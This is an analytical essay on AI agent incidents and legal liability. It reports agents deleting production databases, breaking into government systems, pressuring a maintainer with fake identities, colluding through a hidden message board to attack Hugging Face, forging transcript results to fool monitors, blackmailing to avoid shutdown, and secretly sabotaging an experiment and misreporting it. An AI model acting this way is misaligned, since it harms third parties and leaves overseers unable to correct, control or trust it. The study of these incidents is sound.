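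Crane later asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, that it hadn't verified this or read Railway's documentation, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that he found this explanation revealing.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of motive. By the time Crane asked, the context would have contained the command, its result and his question. A model that continues such a record will tend to produce a fitting apology, whether or not the apology describes what happened in the network earlier. Similarly, the model in Shkolnikov's game named a secret number that it had not chosen beforehand. The log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, so Crane could check that part of the confession. He couldn't check the claim that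 the agent had guessed, because an agent that never considered which environment the volume belonged to would leave the same log as one that considered it and guessed wrong.

The agent's task is better evidence that losing the live data was a mistake, because the loss did not help with the routine work the agent was doing.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported a similar loss with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. The agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It said that it had panicked. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he then did. Because the agent was wrong about something so easy to check, its claim that it panicked is weak evidence of its state of mind.

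### A research task that ended in a break-in

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on healthcare when it broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and reached three other government systems. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* reports that the agent had run into blocks while looking for information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The service holds aggregate statistics on Medicare and medicines, and the government keeps individual claims on separate systems.

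Albanese's phrase describes what the agent did, but not why. Most people take a barrier on a government site as a refusal. An agent may treat it like a broken link and look for another way to get the same figures. Live Science's account doesn't establish whether this agent treated the barrier more like a refusal or a broken link, or which of OpenAI's safeguards were running.

Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". The Medicare case fits this, since nobody had asked for a break-in and the research task did not specify a method. Live Science suggests that an agent researching public information may not need unrestricted internet access or credentials for sensitive systems.

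### AISI's cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July 2026 and published much more about it. It was testing seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and disabled the filters developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

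| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful. AISI found no resulting harm, but it notes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

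These figures suggest that Mythos 5 crossed the line in about a fifth of its runs, but they are too limited to give a precise rate. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI attributes this behaviour to the agents trying to complete the task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This resembles ImpossibleBench, where many agents cheated on tasks they couldn't complete honestly. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet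 use, because it hadn't seen a clear need for such instructions with models that had been through alignment training.

AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. An agent that believed the maintainer was simulated would have been mistaken about how far its actions reached, as in the PocketOS incident, but the real maintainer would have received the same messages. The agent's efforts to look innocent don't show which it believed, because it would also have had to deceive a simulated maintainer to get the code accepted.

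### The scale of the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test in which each agent may use only one specified weakness. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the others and the internet. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied their software packages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

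According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about six days after the attack ended, and informed Hugging Face the next day. None of the agents tried to alert a person, and a search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it.

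Most of the agents OpenAI started never took part. If there were 20,000, then 6% joined the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. But large numbers make rare discoveries likely. Suppose that each agent had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a way to leave messages for the others:

```
P(at least one of 20,000 finds it)  =  1 − (1 − 1/5000)^20000  ≈  0.98
```

After that, the other agents only had to come across the messages. The attack itself spread the same way. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on the board, and one found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents that had found neither the credentials nor the extraction method then joined in. Testing one agent at a time would miss this kind of spread.

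### Hard tasks and a mistake about scoring

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to tasks that the agents couldn't solve. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the 700 that some model had solved:

```
(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)  ≈  47
```

It isn't clear how many of these tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken through the intended weakness. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, possibly because some recorded solutions used a different route.

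Agents set to higher reasoning effort were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI chose these settings, so the rise doesn't merely reflect hard tasks taking longer. But a higher setting gives an agent both more persistence and more time to come across the board, and the published figures don't separate these two effects.

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. A solution in ExploitGym is a secret string that an agent should be able to read only after breaking into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that OpenAI would also check their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained without breaking into the target. OpenAI used no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have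 got a perfect score by submitting the strings they already had.

So the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, even by the measure they were trying to satisfy. Like the PocketOS incident, it was partly a case of mistaken belief. The PocketOS agent apparently didn't know that its command would reach live data, whereas the Hugging Face agents knew that they were attacking an outside company, as their notes on scope show. They wrongly believed that they needed to.

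OpenAI also had warnings before the attack. During training in May, agents had left notes for each other on a package server. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the server, blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages.

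### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI treats the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring software. They used an AI system to classify 100 agents, but nobody checked the results closely. It classified about 60% as primarily seeking the scoring software and about 30% as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

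The investigators' interpretation fits the timeline better, because many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution and so had little reason to look for one. But the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt could contain both a solution and clues about scoring. OpenAI's broader description, that the agents were looking for a way to pass without doing the task as intended, fits either motive.

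How to prevent this behaviour depends on what the agents are looking for. If they are looking for solutions, a developer can keep those out of reach. Telling agents how they will be scored might stop them looking elsewhere for that information, but in this case it would also have revealed that their shortcut would work.

Neither motive explains why several agents took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, in order to get results that might help the others. OpenAI suggests that the models learned to cooperate when they were trained with an official tool for working in teams, where helping other agents is useful, and then did the same in a setting where nobody had asked for it. This is plausible, but it means that "the agent was trying to complete its task" is too simple a description, because an agent that sacrifices its own run is no longer pursuing the goal in its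 prompt.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents managed to falsify the records. Agents had developed ways to make a transcript show a false result for a command, hoping to fool a check they expected. Wijk and colleagues found such results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, all of them obvious small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs. The discrepancy should be resolved, because nearly everything outsiders know about the agents' reasons comes from the transcripts.

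### Anthropic's staged dilemmas

An incident happens once, usually in conditions that nobody can repeat, but researchers can run an experiment many times and vary the model. Anthropic published the best-known examples in 2025 under the name "agentic misalignment". It placed models from several companies in fictional scenarios where an agent could achieve its goal by doing harm, such as blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

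Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one test. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A perfect score can mean very little if developers have trained the model on similar examples, as *Teaching Claude why* acknowledges. Training on prompts very close to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, improved behaviour more widely, although neither resembled the tests. Newer models have therefore probably improved, but the absence of blackmail in one scenario is not enough to establish that.

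In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They wrote workplace scenarios, used an AI system to simulate the agent's surroundings, and read the transcripts for harmful behaviour. In one scenario, the agent worked for an AI company and had objected to a training experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had heard the objection and decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had run normally. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions about the run.

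The researchers then ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. They counted secret sabotage separately from cases where the agent interfered without permission but told the team.

| Model | Secret sabotage, of 20 runs | Open interference, of 20 runs | Wrote that this might be a test, of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 0 to 2 |
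| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 0 to 2 |

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. The method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars puts the true rate between 34% and 74% for 11 cases in 20, and between 0% and 16% for none in 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly differs from the other models in this scenario, but the table doesn't rule out occasional secret sabotage by the others.

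Another difficulty is that the one model that often sabotaged the experiment in secret was also the one that most often suspected a test. Within its own runs, though, it sabotaged in secret about as often whether it mentioned a possible test (7 of 12 runs) or not (4 of 8).

In another scenario, a fictional founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. The model sent out misleading notices and removed the payment from a file, and refused only when he asked it to alter the minutes of a board meeting. The harmful intention was the founder's, and the model did damage by following his instructions. In another run, it disobeyed him and warned the investors.

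### The charge of contrivance

These scenarios are so artificial that they may reveal little about ordinary use, as their designers largely concede. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and often adjusted the details to suit the models they were working with. Another model's low failure rate may only mean that nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The ape language research that Summerfield and colleagues discuss went wrong partly because researchers gave too much weight to striking examples.

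Selection is even stronger in *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), which offered prizes for examples of agents misbehaving. The organisers received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Their criteria included whether a case was likely to go viral, and contributors could keep refining a scenario until it met them. One winning prompt threatened the agent with destruction. In another, an agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi without writing a program. It wrote one anyway, and when the software flagged this as cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded the violation. Turtayev and colleagues mark suggestive wording in the winning prompts, and they distinguish this kind of search from finding unprompted misbehaviour in the wild. The share of submissions that won does not measure how often agents misbehave.

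The objection rules out reading the 96% as a forecast. It is weaker against the claim that a model can behave this way when the situation allows it, because one genuine example is enough to show that. Real events have also weakened the objection. Nobody at AISI wrote a scenario in which an agent could pressure a maintainer with fake identities. Lynch and colleagues describe another case outside the laboratory, in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. They say it did this to coerce him into changing his mind, although that is an inference from its actions.

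Inferring a model's motives is difficult even in a controlled experiment. Lynch and colleagues treat the models' written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect why the models acted as they did. They also look at what alternatives a model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. This is close to the method that the formal accounts of intention recommend, and much better than relying on one transcript.

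### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the collection harder to dismiss as contrived.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published safety documents | 21 |
| A post by OpenAI | 3 |
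| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR's *June 2026 progress report* scores each incident on overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and on deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

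The word "knowingly" makes the collection less useful for estimating harm in general. An agent that deletes one database believing it is another has not knowingly overreached, so losses like the one at PocketOS can fall outside the definition. Applying the definition also requires judging what the agent knew, and METR used a language model to grade the incidents, often from short public descriptions.

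The collection began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the agents they use internally. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents because it published more detailed descriptions, so the list doesn't show that its models misbehave most. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the most interesting. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

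### What the evidence can't show

AISI and OpenAI ran their tests without the usual filters against hacking, and OpenAI also left out the system prompts and automatic review that its public products use. The more than hundredfold drop in OpenAI's preliminary tests with its public instructions and harness suggests that these omissions mattered a great deal. OpenAI also found that its automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

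A hundredfold drop is large, but the number of agents that still attack depends on the starting rate. If 5% of agents attacked outside systems without the safeguards, 0.05% would still do so with them, or 10 agents out of 20,000. That might be too few to form a group like the one in July, and the damage would then fall by more than a hundredfold. But it took only one agent to find the credentials. OpenAI, whose models did the damage, also ran the experiments, so independent researchers would need to repeat them.

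The safeguards don't cover every kind of failure. The PocketOS and Replit agents were commercial products in ordinary use, and a filter against hacking probably would not have stopped a coding agent from deleting the wrong database. METR believes that most of the public incidents in its collection also happened in real use. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in its own tests it had found that the model had problems staying within scope and seeking authorisation. Newer models can therefore have these problems too, but testing can catch them before release.

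None of this reveals how often agents cause harm in everyday use. The number of known incidents depends on several unknown quantities:

```
known incidents  =  runs × rate × share noticed × share made public
```

Suppose people had run agents 44 million times and 44 incidents were known. The rate would be one in a million if every incident had come to light, but one in ten thousand if only 1% had. Incidents may not always come to light quickly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost three months to notify the Australian government. OpenAI has since said that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems.

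The July investigation was also narrow. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether such an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether its behaviour resulted from particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer the last two questions. OpenAI has examined the training, but no outside group has checked its findings.

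## Judging risk and responsibility without proof of intent

Outside experts still disagree with OpenAI about why its agents attacked Hugging Face. An administrator has to decide what an agent may do on a server before such disputes are settled, and a court has to decide who pays for a loss even if nobody ever establishes what the agent intended. Both can base much of their decision on facts that anyone can check.

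### Four things to check

| Question | Where to look | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Accounts, stored credentials, network access | Every folder its shell account can open |
| Can its actions be undone? | Backups, delays before deletion | Only if a second copy exists |
| How many actions does it take before anyone looks? | Approval settings, working hours | All of them, if the administrator is asleep |
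| How completely are its limits stated? | The prompt and the permissions | Nothing says who owns "old_exports" |

People easily underestimate an agent's reach. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes a post by PocketOS's founder, who wrote that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and that he had no idea the token could delete anything. An administrator therefore has to consider every credential the agent could find, as well as the ones it was meant to use.

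Stated limits are the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can list everything they leave out. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may hand work to others. An administrator who doubts the wording can instead restrict the agent's permissions, which are easier to inspect.

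### The same model with different permissions

Suppose a firm runs the disk agent 1,000 times, and in 1% of runs the model wrongly classifies a folder as unneeded. Losing such a folder costs $20,000. At first the agent has read-only access, so it can only recommend deletions, and the administrator catches nine in ten of the mistakes. Then the firm lets the agent delete folders itself, with no way to undo a deletion.

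```
read-only access:   1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $20,000  =   $20,000
deletion rights:    1,000 × 0.01 × 1.0 × $20,000  =  $200,000
```

The model makes the same ten mistakes in both cases, but the expected loss is ten times higher in the second. These figures are invented. The gap disappears if the administrator approves every recommendation without reading it. Read-only access can also cause harm, since an agent that can read payroll files and reach the internet could leak them, and nobody can undo a leak.

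### Railway's 48-hour undo

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour undo to deletions requested by programs, and it now delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, that Railway's software had treated the agent's request like one from any deployment script. The token covered the user's whole account, the widest scope Railway offers, although tokens for a single project were available.

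The danger didn't depend on AI. The Railway help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) reports that another customer lost a storage volume the same way on 13 April. The thread doesn't show whether an agent or an ordinary script made the request, but an undo option would have helped whatever the cause or motive.

An undo works only if somebody notices the loss in time. If the time to notice varies randomly around an average of m days, with the same chance of discovery each day, then the chance of noticing within a window of w days is:

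```
P(noticed in time)  =  1 − e^(−w/m)
```

With a two-day undo window, the chance that someone notices the loss in time is 86% if people take a day on average to notice, and 9% if they take three weeks. In the example above, the undo would cut the expected loss from $200,000 to about $27,000 in the first case, but only to about $182,000 in the second. It is therefore much more useful for a live database, where people would notice a loss quickly, than for a folder of old exports.

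### What an undo leaves uncovered

Railway's newer connection for AI tools offers only a fixed set of operations, but an agent can still misuse a permitted operation, and it may also find another way in. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that an agent can't "go rogue" through the connection because of this limit. By Abdelwahab's account, Railway already had many safeguards in April, and the agent bypassed them by calling an older interface directly.

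An agent that works around limits also undermines the usual case for having several safeguards. Suppose there are three, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But an agent that got past the first by looking for a gap will probably look for one in the others. If it succeeds 30% of the time with each of those, the chance of getting past all three is:

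```
0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3  =  0.0009
```

That is 900 times higher. The four questions aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on the agent's dispositions, specifically whether it stops at a barrier and whether it behaves differently when watched. Developers can test for both without establishing human-like intent.

### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

Lawyers have a similar problem when a rule depends on a state of mind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the view that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense. On that view, if liability requires intention, a company could escape liability by using an AI agent instead of a person.

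Ayres and Balkin propose two methods that courts already use. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and deploy the AI. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care from people, such as trustees managing someone else's money, a company that uses AI for the job would have the same duty.

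Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. Suppose somebody asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and it invents some. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test makes little sense for a language model. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the model's designers took reasonable steps, such as testing and filtering, to reduce the risk, as a court might ask about a badly designed machine.

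Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law is more lenient with people. Speakers who fear being sued over honest mistakes may keep quiet, whereas an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be intimidated. This is convincing for the program, but a developer who fears being sued may block accurate statements about public figures. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this by asking only for reasonable precautions.

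Their proposal depends less on the premise that agents lack intentions than the title suggests. An agent with intentions would still have no money to pay damages, and the people who deployed it would still be the ones able to change its permissions.

### Negligence, product liability and employers

The accounts department can't sue its own firm, so suppose "old_exports" held a client's records. The client could try three kinds of claim.

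| Basis | Who would pay | What the client would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm that deployed the agent | The firm took too little care, and this caused the loss |
| Strict product liability | The agent's manufacturer | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the loss |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | The firm that deployed the agent | The deletion would have been wrongful if an employee had done it on the job |

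The American judge Learned Hand gave negligence a simple formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent:

```
B  <  P · L
```

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. In the example, read-only access prevents an expected loss of $180,000. If checking a recommendation takes five minutes of an administrator's time at $60 an hour, 1,000 checks cost $5,000, so a firm that skipped them would have a weak defence. The formula uses facts about the set-up, not the agent's state of mind.

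Defendants in a negligence case can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* predicts that AI developers will make this argument whenever the exact chain of events was new or obscure, and argues that accepting it would misallocate responsibility. That seems right for most of the cases described so far. It is easy to predict that an agent with access to live data may delete some of it, even if hardly anyone would predict that the agent would find a token in an unrelated file.

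Under strict product liability, the client does not have to prove carelessness, but a court must still decide what counts as a defect. If every agent on the market wrongly deletes a folder in 1% of runs, a manufacturer could argue that this is not a defect because buyers should expect it.

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Ayres and Balkin use this rule as a model for AI agents, because people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing an employee with software. The model fits the disk case well, because the agent was doing the job it was given. It fits the Medicare break-in less well, because employers can often avoid liability when an employee acts far outside the job.

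### Offences that require intent

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. The main American statute also requires intentional access. Both laws suit cases where someone tells an agent to break into a system, because that person is using the agent as a tool. They are harder to apply when an agent breaks in without being told to, for example while researching healthcare spending. A prosecutor cannot charge the software, because it is not a person, and the people behind it may not have known about the break-in.

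The Hugging Face attack shows that the elements of such an offence can be split between different parties. An agent wrote the note about lacking authorisation, and OpenAI's staff had let an earlier run continue despite a warning. The staff's decision might support a claim of carelessness against OpenAI, but it is very different from intending to enter another company's systems.

Other legal systems have the same difficulty. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) describes criminal intent as a hurdle under Maltese law when an AI system causes a criminal act. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for designing agents to obey the law, because they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them.

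Ayres and Balkin's approach works better for compensation than for punishment. Convicting a researcher of unauthorised access because she took inadequate precautions would treat her carelessness as deliberate intrusion. Legislators who want to punish such carelessness could create a separate offence for it.

### California's AB 316

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. In the resulting case, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the case as an attempt to use this defence, and notes that no defendant was known to have succeeded with it.

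In California, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read AB 316 as excluding any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The Assembly approved the amended bill a week later by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

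AB 316 changes less than it may appear to, because claimants must still prove every element of their case. If a car rental customer sued PocketOS over the deletion, PocketOS couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could blame Railway for providing no way to undo the deletion. AB 316 wouldn't easily apply to Railway, which hadn't developed, modified or used the agent.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

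The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further by not requiring fault. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective.

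The Directive would not help PocketOS or the firm with the full disk. Only natural persons can claim, and the recitals exclude data with any professional use. Eversheds Sutherland's summary instead excludes only data used exclusively for work, which is the Directive's rule for other property. Someone whose agent deletes her family photographs could have a claim, unless she can restore them from a backup at no cost, in which case she has suffered no material loss. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) therefore advises companies to treat backup and restore as a way to limit their liability. An undo like Railway's could also limit liability.

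Developers usually hold an agent's full records, but a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. In Germany, it can also order third parties to disclose evidence, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market from that day. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, out of 27 states, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Since a directive generally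 binds private companies only through national law, claimants in a late state may have to wait for the new rules.

### Disagreement about stricter rules

At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a representative of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce said that Germany's draft product liability law went beyond what the EU required and could make products more expensive. A consumer federation considered the draft too weak and wanted people to have a right to information before they sue.

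Neither new law places a heavy burden on companies that only deploy agents. AB 316 removes a defence without adding a duty, and the Directive mainly affects manufacturers and sellers. The complaint is stronger against liability modelled on employment, which could make a small firm pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect. The firm can still set the agent's permissions, buy insurance, or choose not to use an agent for that job.

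Others think gaps will remain however strict the rules are, because every rule needs a defendant. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on organisations and objects that the law has treated as persons, from Roman associations to rivers. These have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace, but an AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position. Rajagopalan doesn't think making agents legal persons would solve this. Kolt adds that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. These are good reasons to require records that link each agent to whoever runs it, which neither AB 316 nor product liability law provides by itself.

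In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue for giving an agent's apparent intentions more legal weight. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They don't want AI systems to become legal persons. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they think the law can attribute intent and responsibility without granting that status.

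Gervais and Nay, like Ayres and Balkin, would let courts ascribe intentions to AI. Ayres and Balkin infer the intention from foreseeable consequences, while Gervais and Nay would also consider how the agent behaved. Considering behaviour could help a court distinguish an agent that misread a folder listing from one that concealed its deletions. It would also bring the disputes about chains of thought into court, where each side could hire an expert to interpret the same transcript. If the developer's tests had already shown its agents concealing what they did, a court could hold that against the developer without deciding what the agents intended.
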